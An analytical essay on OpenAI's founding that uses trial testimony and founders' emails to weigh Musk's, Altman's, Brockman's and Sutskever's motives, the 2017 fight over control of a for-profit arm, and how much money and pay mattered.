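Musk says a conversation with Google co-founder Larry Page inspired him to found OpenAI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk testified at the trial that Page had called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species. According to Musk, Page was unconcerned by the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. Musk gave this testimony as a plaintiff, about ten years after the events. If it is accurate, it is a reason to worry about Google's owners more than about Hassabis.

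Musk said in his deposition that recruiting Sutskever had ended his friendship with Page, who had not spoken to him since, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. Losing the friendship makes it less likely that Musk faked the quarrel. But he may not have expected to lose it, and someone who only wanted the best researcher in the field would have risked it too.

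Google's resources were a good reason for concern. In July 2017, OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had around 100,000.

The case against Hassabis personally was much weaker. Brockman testified that Musk was "fixated" on him and opened a dinner about AI by asking, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?", according to *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, Digitpatrox's repost of an article by The Verge's Hayden Field. In 2016 Musk described an earlier dinner with Hassabis as "extremely alarming", but the complaint that followed was about how far ahead DeepMind was. In July 2018 Zilis passed on a rumour that some of Hassabis's inner circle met in a London coffee shop without their phones because they thought he might be spying on their messages. She had heard it from two friends, one of them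 Altman, who ran a competing laboratory.

The best support for Musk's "one mind" remark is Hassabis's own strategy. Hassabis hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by gathering the best developers into a single team, according to *Book review*, a post on the web forum LessWrong about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*. Supporters called this the "singleton" vision, and it was sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. So Musk was describing a real plan, though he left out its purpose. Altman had also used the Manhattan Project comparison in May 2015, when he hoped to recruit many of the top 50 researchers. Both sides wanted to run a single project that would lead the field.

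Hassabis saw OpenAI as a betrayal. Mallaby writes that Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, listened to its plans, and then used what they had heard "to double-cross him". On this account, OpenAI's founders could have tried to influence DeepMind from its safety board but chose to compete with it. Musk could answer that an advisory seat gave him no power over what Google eventually did.

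Hassabis describes his aims much as OpenAI's founders described theirs. He told Fortune (2026) that "getting AGI safely over the line for humanity" was much more important than the commercial race, though a public interview is no better evidence of his motives than it would be of Musk's. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) says Hassabis was more focused on curing disease and advancing science, while Musk was obsessed with the idea of Hassabis and his bosses dominating the technology.

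His private email of January 2016 is more informative, because he raised safety with a rival when no journalist was involved. He may also have had a competitive reason, since openness was helping OpenAI recruit. But DeepMind could read and use whatever OpenAI published, so it would have lost access to some research if OpenAI had published less.

There is also evidence that Hassabis did not have the final say at Google. When he sold DeepMind in 2014, he obtained a pledge that the military would not use its technology, but the pledge later ended, as Perrigo (2025) discusses in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*. The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?* examines Google's reorganisation of the laboratory in August 2026, when Hassabis went from running it to being its chairman. The founders could not have known any of this in 2015, but it suggests that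 they had more reason to fear Google than Hassabis.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher but not a founder, still accuses Hassabis of planning to be an "AGI dictator", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*. The emails show that the founders suspected this, but are not evidence that he planned it.

### A fear of Google or a wish to win?

If the founders had mainly feared concentrated power, they should have been wary of any large company. Their dealings with Microsoft in September 2016 are a partial test of this. Musk said the proposed terms for cheap compute made him feel "nauseous", but he was objecting to a clause that would have had OpenAI promote Microsoft's products. He accepted the deal once Microsoft dropped that requirement and let either side leave at any time. He had already told Altman that he slightly preferred Microsoft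 to Amazon because he thought Jeff Bezos was "a bit of a tool". None of these reasons concerned the concentration of power. Still, Musk could consistently have feared Google and not Microsoft, since Microsoft was only selling computing time and nobody in these emails treated it as a contender to build AGI.

By July 2017, Sutskever wanted OpenAI to overtake Google, not just balance its power. His list of what OpenAI needed that month included "an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought one chip design would put it on nearly equal terms with Google, and exclusive access to another, made by the start-up Cerebras, would put it far ahead of everyone. With enough money, he wrote, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". The list is compatible with fear of Google, since people who sincerely believe that a rival is dangerous may also want a lead over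 it, but it does not fit the promise of a world in which nobody holds too much of AI's power.

Musk came closest to ranking his priorities in December 2016, in a private email to associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company. He wrote that DeepMind was moving very fast and that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up. Making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", he said, because people felt less urgency. A year after the launch, his concern about falling behind DeepMind had led him to question the structure that was supposed to protect OpenAI's mission.

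The founders set up OpenAI largely to keep Google from reaching AGI first, and Musk seems to have believed that a Google victory would be dangerous. He said so both publicly and privately, and to people with different interests. But he also strongly wanted to win, and the emails rarely make it possible to tell the two motives apart. Either could explain, for example, why he worried about looking "hopeless" next to Google's spending.

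### Musk's forecasts of failure

In January 2018 Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that, without immediate and dramatic action, everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". He also rejected a plan to raise money by selling a cryptocurrency because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

OpenAI (2024) later summarised this as a prediction of certain failure "unless we merged into Tesla". That summary combines two messages. In the first, Musk named two possible paths, a major expansion of either OpenAI or Tesla's AI work, and thought that both might happen at once. He then forwarded the discussion to Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI researcher whom he had hired for Tesla the previous June. Karpathy replied that OpenAI was burning cash, could not compete with Google, a company worth $800 billion, and might even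 be helping Google "for free" by publishing its research. He thought the most promising option was to attach OpenAI to Tesla and fund the research with revenue from self-driving vehicles. After that reply, Musk wrote that Tesla was the only path that "could even hope to hold a candle to Google", though he still rated its chances as small.

Musk had an interest in this conclusion, because he ran Tesla. He could also help make the forecast come true. In February, as he was leaving the board, he texted Zilis that they would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla, and that OpenAI was unlikely to be "a serious force" if he focused on Tesla's AI work. Zilis was more worried about Hassabis. She urged Musk to find a way to "slow him down", calling it the only clearly good action she could see. Musk doubted he could do so "in a meaningful way".

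Musk gave the same explanation that November to Gabe Newell, the co-founder of the video game company Valve. He said he had lost confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and hoped that Tesla had "at least a dark horse chance to keep Google honest". Although the forecast was convenient for Tesla, Musk probably believed it, since Newell had no part in the quarrel over OpenAI and Musk had less reason to justify himself to him.

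Musk gave his bleakest estimate in late December 2018, when he wrote to Altman and others that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough because OpenAI immediately needed billions a year. "Unfortunately," he wrote, "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis." Altman asked to meet. He thought OpenAI had a good plan for raising the capital but agreed that it was moving too slowly.

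Less than two years later, Altman was using Musk's argument. In October 2020, just after Musk had complained publicly about OpenAI's exclusive licence to Microsoft, Altman texted him that there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars". He wrote that Microsoft was the way to get them with the least compromise. Altman was defending himself to the person most likely to accept that reason, so the text is only modest evidence of his motives. But he was now using the wish to keep AGI from Google, which had been an argument for starting a nonprofit in 2015, to justify taking Microsoft's money.

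Microsoft's billions changed OpenAI's resources, so nobody can know whether Musk's 0% estimate would have been right without them. His other prediction, that OpenAI would "only get further behind", was wrong. ChatGPT put OpenAI ahead of Google in 2022, and Google spent the next few years catching up. Under Hassabis, it made enough progress that OpenAI declared a "code red", according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma*.

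## What did the 2017 fight over control show?

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders agreed that they could not catch Google on donations alone. They spent August and September negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise more, but the talks collapsed over who would control it. The negotiation is useful evidence because the founders had to choose between things they wanted. A founder who cared only about beating Google had good reason to accept almost any terms that brought in the money, while one who wanted to keep AGI out of one person's hands had to consider what those terms would mean if the company succeeded.

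### The first proposals

On 13 July, after a meeting with Musk, Brockman told Zilis that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later, Musk forwarded them a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and said it was maybe "another reason to change course". Brockman answered that OpenAI should stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit that did research and built hardware in 2018, and later turn into a government project. On 11 August, an OpenAI program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk wrote, "This is the triggering event." In the messages OpenAI published from these weeks, nobody argued for staying a nonprofit.

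Brockman testified about an angry meeting the same month. Musk had just given him and Sutskever a Tesla each, which felt to Brockman like "buttering us up", according to *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*. Sutskever, an amateur painter, brought Musk a painting of a Tesla in return. In Brockman's account, as reported in *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*, Musk sat in silence for several minutes after the others refused him control, then said "I decline", stormed around the table, seized the painting and asked when they would be leaving OpenAI. The talks still went on for weeks afterwards. Brockman is a defendant and was recalling a meeting from almost nine years earlier. If his memory is accurate, it shows how much Musk wanted control but not why he wanted it.

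*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the full message Zilis sent Musk just after midnight on 28 August, with seven questions that Brockman and Sutskever were still trying to settle. They wanted to know whether Musk required absolute control at the start, how long it would last, how many hours he would work, what he would do with that time, whether his control should depend on his hours, how to divide the shares, and how much money to raise. They could accept Musk having more control if he put in more time, or less control if he put in less, but not more control with less time.

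The only position Zilis called "non-negotiable" was their demand for an "ironclad" agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI, with power shared out after an initial two or three years. She thought they would settle for giving Musk "near full control" until then, provided he worked five to ten hours a week and could be overruled in extreme cases.

Musk replied seven minutes later: "This is very annoying. Please encourage them to go start a company." The terms would have given him nearly all the initial control he later said he needed. In exchange, he would have had to accept an end date and a few hours of work each week. He may have objected to the end date, but he may equally have resented the demand on his time, or having to bargain at all with people whose laboratory he was funding.

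By 4 September there was a new proposal, which Zilis and Brockman discussed by text. Musk would always have three board seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was more. One of them wrote that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60", meaning 50 to 60% of the shares. OpenAI attributes this message to Zilis, while *OpenAI Email Archives* attributes it to Brockman. Brockman probably wrote it, because the same sender's previous message answers a question Zilis had just asked. Either way, the figure is the writer's impression of what Musk had said. According to CTV News, Altman testified that Musk at first suggested 90% and then came down, "but it always was a majority".

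The others were prepared to let Musk own more than half the company. Local News Matters describes a proposal in which Brockman and Sutskever gave Musk a bare majority and themselves 11% each. Piedmont Exedra reports Brockman's testimony that the shares were important, but that the founders could not resolve their disagreement over control.

### The board arithmetic

Early on 13 September, Musk sent Sutskever and Brockman a plan for the board. Holders of common stock, the ordinary shares that founders and employees usually own, would elect three directors, in practice Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. First-round investors would appoint four, and Musk would hold a "supermajority" of that round. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". In its commentary on the email, OpenAI quotes the words about initial control but omits the promise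 that this would change, though it prints the full text underneath.

Musk specified "four (not three)" seats. With three, he would have had as many votes as the other founders combined, so he could have blocked them but would have needed one of their votes to act. With four, he would have had 4 of 7 votes and could have passed ordinary decisions even if all three other founders opposed him.

He expected the board to grow to twelve directors, or to sixteen if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". As it grew, his four seats would have counted for less:

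| Directors on the board | Musk's share of the votes | Votes needed to add another director |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 6 |
| 8 | 50% | 7 |
| 12 | 33% | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | 15 |

Musk called 25% his "min comfort level". He would have lost his majority as soon as an eighth director joined, so the promise that his control would change quickly seemed plausible.

The last column shows why Musk could have blocked the dilution he was promising. A new director needed the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could refuse, and Musk would have appointed four. At least three of his own appointees would have had to vote for the eighth director, which would have ended his majority. The board would then have needed eight more appointments under the same rule to reach sixteen.

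The other founders had three votes, so they could also have blocked new directors, but a deadlock would have kept the board at seven members, where Musk had the majority. The rule also applied to removing directors, so nobody could have dismissed Musk's appointees without his agreement. The other founders' seats were less secure, because they could lose them by leaving the company or losing the confidence of the common shareholders. The plan set no deadline for expanding the board, although two weeks earlier Brockman and Sutskever had asked for one.

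Musk may not have intended it to work this way. Requiring broad consent for new directors is a reasonable way to keep out people some directors distrust. He wrote that he was "super tired" and that the plan seemed "approx right". He also wrote that if everyone else invited onto the board was "truly against us, we should probably lose". By "us" he meant himself and the other founders, who would together have had 7 of 16 votes. Someone determined to keep control permanently would have had little reason to volunteer that. But Musk also said that in his experience a single vote on a good board was almost never decisive, and if he believed this, he did not need the fourth seat.

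Two days later his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered "Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc." as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The founders called this a "B-corp". At the trial Musk described the talks as "brainstorming" and said the company turned out not to be needed, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* (2026). Registering a company is cheap and easy to reverse, so it does not prove he had made a final decision. But he had gone well beyond brainstorming, since he had specified who would elect the directors, how many each side would have and how to replace them.

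### "Honest Thoughts"

On the afternoon of 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had both signed. The two had been about to make a final commitment, which included a non-solicit agreement (a promise not to recruit colleagues for another venture). The day before, they had realised they had withheld several concerns because they were afraid of losing Musk and Altman as partners.

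They began the part addressed to Musk by saying they wanted to work with him so much that they were willing to give up their shares and personal control and make themselves "easily firable". But they said they had been "careless" about what control would mean for the world, because it had seemed arrogant to plan for success. They warned that the structure under discussion gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but they said they had learned from the negotiation that absolute control was "extremely important" to him.

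As an example, they pointed out that Musk had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he had said he hated being a chief executive and would rather not be one. They feared that as the company approached AGI he would keep his power "despite current intent to the contrary".

Brockman and Sutskever accepted that Musk might sincerely intend to give up control, but they predicted that he would change his mind and objected to any structure that depended on him keeping to that intention. Musk had earlier answered this worry by telling them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They replied that once a company was close to building AGI, the company would matter more than any individual, so a threat to resign would no longer restrain him. They then compared the danger to the "AGI dictatorship" that Musk feared from Hassabis.

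They also expected that if the founders bought the chip company Cerebras, Musk would make the purchase through Tesla, which had a duty to its shareholders rather than to OpenAI's mission. They thought the nonprofit had worked because Altman acted as a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk. They wrote that they had been ready to leave long-term control unresolved, but that "Sam stood his ground".

They told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgment either, because they did not understand his "cost function". In machine learning, a cost function is the quantity a system learns to minimise, so they meant they could not tell what he was trying to achieve. He too wanted to be chief executive, and his stated reasons kept changing. They asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his "political goals" and how his thinking had changed over time.

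Finally, Brockman and Sutskever criticised themselves for not pressing Musk about control because they had let the prospect of money in two or three years affect their decisions. They compared themselves to AI experts who dismiss safety because they do not believe they will build AGI. They also said they had not spoken their "full truth", and asked that all four founders meet that day.

The email is strong evidence that Brockman and Sutskever cared about who controlled AGI. They risked losing their main funder, offended both of their more powerful partners, and admitted to faults that neither partner had accused them of in writing. They may also have had a less flattering motive, since the agreement would have limited their freedom to leave and start something with their colleagues, and they objected only when they were about to sign it.

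An email from Musk's side of the negotiation supports the more favourable reading. Lopatto and Field (2026), reporting from the trial, quote what Zilis wrote to Birchall that September about the two men's refusal to let Musk, or anyone else, control OpenAI: "You and I can argue that's stupid all we want ...". Zilis and Birchall both worked for Musk, and she had no reason to make the objection sound more principled than it was.

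### The replies

Musk answered nine minutes later. "This is the final straw," he wrote. He told them they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was a fool who was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Less than an hour later, he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table".

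In his reply, Musk complained about money and loyalty. He did not deny wanting absolute control or say that he needed it to protect the mission. This fits the view that he wanted control mainly to protect what he had paid for, but he answered a detailed criticism in only nine minutes and may simply have written down what hurt most.

At the trial Musk said that the others "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously" and had not been entirely honest with him. The email partly supports his account, since Brockman and Sutskever admitted in it that they had held back and had changed their minds at the last moment. According to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*, Musk also testified that Altman had first supported his plan and then persuaded them to oppose it. Altman may well have influenced them, given their praise for how he stood his ground. But they also questioned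 Altman's motives in the same email, which they would hardly have done if they were just repeating his arguments.

Altman replied the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. The version on OpenAI's website lists all three replies at 2:17 p.m. on 20 September, which makes it look as if he answered at once. In his one-sentence email, he did not explain why he wanted to be chief executive or whether AGI was his main motivation.

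On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and understood that they would have to guarantee they would stay. That evening she summarised a conversation with Altman. He had lost a lot of trust in the two of them and had found their messages inconsistent and at times "childish". He had told them he needed ten days away to think about how much he could trust them and wanted to work with them. He was also bothered that they had kept the whole staff informed during the negotiation, which he thought had distracted the team.

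Altman was more hopeful than Musk about funding a nonprofit and saw a definite path to tens of millions of dollars. Zilis wrote that "Holden", annoyed by the plan for a for-profit, had talked of giving much more if OpenAI dropped it, and Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* takes him to be Holden Karnofsky, an OpenAI board member at the time whose foundation, Open Philanthropy, had given OpenAI $30 million that year. It also concludes that neither Altman nor Musk took the criticism well, but Altman's reaction is known only through Zilis, and "childish" may be her word.

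Musk still wanted more power after the for-profit plan had failed. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says that in early October Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that to "commit" to the nonprofit, they would have to give Musk two more board seats, agree not to quit for a period, and sign a non-solicit agreement. They never accepted. Musk did not apply a non-solicit rule to his own companies. He had recruited Karpathy to Tesla in June, and Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes an email in which he told a Neuralink executive that he had "no problem if you pitch people at OpenAI".

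### The Tesla proposal and Musk's departure

Musk next tried to bring OpenAI into Tesla. According to OpenAI, he said a few weeks later that it was a happy accident the for-profit had never materialised, because it could not have raised enough money. He offered an immediate budget of $1 billion, which would then grow exponentially, but the staff did not want to work at Tesla. Lopatto and Field quote a note from the trial in which someone complained that "they haven't internalized the advantages to burying this in Tesla for stealth advantage". Whoever wrote it saw secrecy as an advantage, even though OpenAI had promised openness.

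In the ruling on FindLaw, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the other three appeared to favour a for-profit affiliate, "while Musk proposed" that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". She dated this proposal to 2017, but the "cash cow" phrase comes from Karpathy's email of 31 January 2018, which Musk endorsed the next day. Her summary also omits the for-profit company that Musk had registered, so it makes the 2017 disagreement look more like one between a donor and three entrepreneurs than the emails do.

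In September, Brockman and Sutskever had worried about buying Cerebras through a company with a duty to its shareholders, and the Tesla proposal had the same weakness. It would also have put their research under a company that Musk already ran, so he would not have had to negotiate over board seats. That makes it look like a second attempt at control. But Musk was also convinced that only Tesla could pay for a serious challenge to Google, and Karpathy, who had less personal power to gain, had reached the same view.

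During the autumn, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever discussed taking control from Musk by removing him from the board while he was urging them to join Tesla, according to Lopatto (2026). Brockman testified that he and Sutskever decided against it because it felt wrong personally, although it seemed right for the mission.

In his email of 31 January, Musk warned that if they could not fix OpenAI, his involvement would "drop to near zero" and he would say so publicly. He refused to be in a position where "the perception of my influence and time doesn't match the reality". He called the board "very weak". Brockman replied that night that OpenAI should expand on its own and do its best to stay a nonprofit, because the "moral high ground" was its biggest tool. Five hours later, Musk forwarded Karpathy's argument for Tesla.

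Musk said goodbye to the staff at a meeting on 20 February. By OpenAI's account, he encouraged them to pursue their own plan to raise billions and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. He had not formally resigned by 25 March, when Zilis told him he was "still technically on the board" and suggested a one-line resignation backdated to the day of the meeting.

### Why did Musk want control?

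Musk testified that he wanted control because he needed to make sure that the company "would go in the right direction" and because he was "providing the vast majority of the capital".

In the first reason, control is a way to protect the mission. This fits his concern about governance in October 2015 and his apparently sincere fear of DeepMind. A founder who thinks a single mistake could hand the future to Google has reason to want the final say, particularly if his partners are younger and have never run a large company.

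But control protects the mission only while the right person has it, and Musk does not seem to have planned who would have it after him. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died. Altman said Musk's answer was "something like" he had not thought about it much, "but maybe I should pass it to my children", and called the moment "hair-raising". OpenAI had already told a similar story in January 2026, but both accounts come from Musk's opponents in the lawsuit.

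If Musk did say it, the remark is poor evidence that he wanted to found a dynasty, since he was answering a question he had not expected. It is better evidence against the safeguard explanation, because someone who wanted control to keep AGI safe would probably have considered who would take over after him.

Musk's unwillingness to accept a written limit also counts against the safeguard explanation. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 30% chance of Musk refusing if he meant to give up control, because he disliked binding himself or expected to renegotiate with later investors, and a 90% chance if he meant to keep it. His refusal would be three times as likely in the second case, so it would raise a 50% suspicion that he meant to keep control to 75%. Altman has a stake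 in the dispute, so the real effect should be smaller. But the emails partly support him, because Brockman and Sutskever asked for an ironclad agreement in August and the plan Musk sent in September did not contain one.

The second reason is that Musk was protecting his money. He testified that "initial control would make sense" if he was "providing almost all the money" and the company was a for-profit, and most investors would agree. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that he said his majority would shrink as others invested, and compared it with his stake in Tesla, which had fallen to about 15%. Altman accepted part of this argument, telling the jury it was "totally true" that Musk was offering a lot of money and a valuable name.

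The comparison with Tesla is less reassuring than Musk intended, because he still runs Tesla. A founder can keep control with far less than half the shares, so a promise to dilute his stake did not address the worry about who would be in charge. A large investor can also protect his money with a veto over major decisions, without being chief executive. If OpenAI's account of October is right, Musk asked for extra board seats even in the nonprofit, where he had no shares to protect, though he may have wanted a say over how it spent his donations.

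OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk wanted control for its own sake. "We are here because Mr. Musk didn't get his way with OpenAI," William Savitt told the jury in his opening statement, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He accused Musk of using promises of funding to bully the founders. Altman thought Musk generally did not trust other people with important decisions and had made it a rule to work only on ventures he controlled, Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI has said that Musk told the other founders in 2017 that he wanted full control because he had been burned in the past by not having it.

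None of this quite describes a love of power for its own sake. Someone who distrusts other people's judgment may want control because he cares about the result, and in that case Altman's explanation and Musk's are similar. The rule about ventures Musk controlled had at least one exception, since he had funded OpenAI for almost two years as one of two co-chairs.

Musk's motives were probably mixed. He probably meant his promise to give up control when he made it, and he had an ordinary investor's reasons to want a majority at first. But those reasons do not explain why he wanted the chief executive's title and a veto over new directors, or why he set no date for giving up control. He wanted more control than he needed to start the company well or to protect his investment, and he preferred no for-profit to one with a fixed limit on his power. That choice is more revealing because he feared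 Google and, by his own reasoning, every month without new money left OpenAI further behind.

### Altman and the chief executive's title

The negotiation is weaker evidence about Altman, although he was also competing to be chief executive. He testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". He had proposed a governing group of five in June 2015, so he did not invent the principle for the trial. But it was also convenient for him in 2017, because defeating Musk's plan removed his only known rival for the job.

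Altman's ambition was not equivalent to Musk's. A chief executive whom the board can dismiss has less power than Musk would have had with four directors of his own, and none of the published proposals gave Altman comparable power. Still, the two colleagues who had worked most closely with him on the negotiation could not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. In March 2019, when OpenAI created its capped-profit company, he told Musk in a list of updates that "we made Greg chairman and me CEO".

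## How much did money matter to the founders?

When Altman first proposed an AI laboratory to Musk in May 2015, he wanted the technology to belong to the world, but he also wanted the people who built it to get "startup-like compensation if it works". So he was thinking about money from the start, though not necessarily for himself.

In the founders' emails, money can mean personal wealth, the pay OpenAI had to offer researchers, or the capital it needed to build AGI. A founder who cared only about the mission would still have had to pay researchers and buy computers, so emails about salaries and fundraising are not evidence of greed. They do record what people gave up, what they promised, and what they thought AGI would cost.

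### What the researchers gave up

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email about pay that Brockman sent to Musk and Altman on 21 February 2016. Founding staff received a salary of $275,000 and 0.25% of Y Combinator (YC) stock. Brockman equated a $125,000 bonus with 0.12% of YC, which would make the 0.25% worth about $260,000 and the whole package about $535,000 a year.

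In a February 2016 email to Elon Musk, Greg Brockman listed what several researchers could earn elsewhere. OpenAI was offering new recruits $300,000 a year including the bonus, which was less than the founding staff's package, but Brockman planned to give Ian Goodfellow the founding terms.

| Researcher | Pay elsewhere, per year | OpenAI package | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba | about $1.25 million (verbal offer from Facebook) | $535,000 | −$715,000 |
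| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 (Facebook) | $300,000 | −$500,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 (Google) | $535,000 | −$230,000 |
| "John", presumably John Schulman | $250,000 (offer from DeepMind) | $535,000 | +$285,000 |

By this calculation, Zaremba gave up about $700,000 a year. The gap was about $100,000 wider when OpenAI first recruited him, because the original salary was $175,000. OpenAI raised the salary the day after the launch and asked each member of the founding team to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers.

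The figure is uncertain. Brockman noted that Facebook had put nothing in writing, and he probably heard the number from Zaremba, who had some reason to quote a high one. Brockman also did not say how often staff received the stock. In November 2015 he had described it as 0.25% of each YC "batch", or intake of start-ups, and YC had two batches a year. If staff therefore received two grants of equal value a year, the sacrifice was about $450,000.

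Zaremba did not choose OpenAI for the highest immediate pay. He may have wanted to help humanity, but he may also have wanted interesting work, brilliant colleagues or a place in the history of AI. Schulman's OpenAI salary alone was higher than DeepMind's offer, so it would be wrong to assume that the whole founding team made a sacrifice.

Researchers might also have hoped to be paid later. Brockman valued the YC stock by discounting it by 20% for each of the eight years before anyone could sell it. Without that discount, the founding staff's 0.25% would eventually be worth about $1.6 million, making OpenAI's package larger than Facebook's offer. That comparison overstates the value of OpenAI's offer, because Zaremba could have invested Facebook's money in the meantime, but it shows how much the size of his sacrifice depended on his patience and his optimism about start-ups.

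A stake in OpenAI itself would have been less likely to pay off. If Zaremba expected to give up $715,000 a year for three years, or about $2.1 million, a 5% chance of owning shares worth $43 million would have been enough to make up for it. In 2015 OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares to give, so few recruits can have counted on this. But Musk had already raised the idea of a company that November, when he told Altman that combining YC stock with a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives" and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

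The February email does not give the founders' own pay. Brockman listed himself, Sutskever and Trevor Blackwell only as "special cases", though he mentioned the numbers that Google "threw at Ilya". When the founders were negotiating over shares in August 2017, Zilis reported Brockman's view that Sutskever had in some ways "contributed millions" by giving up what he could have earned at Google. Sutskever's choice in 2015 is still good evidence that something mattered to him more than immediate pay, but by 2017 his sacrifice had become an argument for giving him a larger stake.

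For the founders, pay was mainly a way to compete for talent. Goodfellow told them he was not primarily concerned with money but wanted to be sure he could buy a house in the Bay Area. The mission attracted researchers, but it was not enough for some of them. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" over pay.

### From $100 million to billions a year

The original plan was to raise $100 million, but Musk persuaded the others to announce $1 billion. Neither figure came from an estimate of what AGI would cost.

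The founders began making such estimates in 2017. In June, Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that researchers had recently learned to combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment. A competitive laboratory therefore needed 10 to 100 times as much hardware as before. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to ensure that compute was "not a constraint". On 12 July, Sutskever wrote that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially, but that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

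Sutskever meant the $10 billion in his email as an upper limit, and only for hardware. In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) presented it as the amount that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought they would need to develop AGI. The founders may have raised their estimate after the email, but the counterclaims make the case for a for-profit look more settled in 2017 than the email does.

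OpenAI's immediate needs were much smaller. In the same email, Sutskever wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. By late August he and Brockman wanted to raise far more than $100 million for the new company, because they thought a data centre alone would cost that much. But in November Brockman wrote, in notes OpenAI has published, that they needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more dollars "wouldn't make us move faster".

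The timing gives some support to the suspicion that the founders used a distant $10 billion to justify a company that would make them rich, since talks about a for-profit began the day after Sutskever's estimate. But the nonprofit could not raise even the smaller sums. Altman testified that OpenAI aimed to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The prediction about hardware was also broadly right. According to OpenAI's counterclaims, GPT-3, its 2020 language model, needed more than 17,000 times the computing power GPT-1 had needed two years earlier.

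In January 2018 the founders considered an initial coin offering (ICO), which raises money by selling a new digital token. Zilis later described the plan as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", so buyers would apparently have paid early for computing time. OpenAI says the aim was to raise $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary, and that in mid-January Musk agreed to the plan and told the others they had solved the long-term funding problem.

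No published email from Musk confirms that he was so enthusiastic. On 21 January Altman warned him that some of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about the ICO and its possible unintended effects. Altman planned to consult the whole staff and stress the need for confidentiality. Musk answered "Absolutely", which could mean that he supported the offering or just that he agreed with consulting the staff. Ten days later he refused to support it, writing, "If something seems too good to be true, it is." Brockman replied that the others had been coming to the same view.

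The founders' interest in a coin offering is evidence that they were looking for capital wherever they could find it. An offering could have paid for computers without making investors part-owners of OpenAI, so the founders' interest is also weak evidence against the idea that they wanted a for-profit mainly for the shares. It is weak because the plan also involved a for-profit subsidiary, and nobody has published who would have owned it.

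By the end of 2018, Musk and Altman had very different ideas of how much money OpenAI needed. On 17 December Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, "even with aggressive growth". Nine days later Musk wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." The statements are compatible because Altman was describing what OpenAI needed to keep operating, while Musk was describing what it needed to be relevant alongside Google. Much of the need for capital therefore came from the decision to compete for the lead.

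### The $1 billion pledge

OpenAI received far less than the $1 billion it announced. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) used its tax filings to put total donations from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million, or 13% of the pledge. TechStory's summary of the same filings reports that YC Research, a donor named at the launch, gave nothing.

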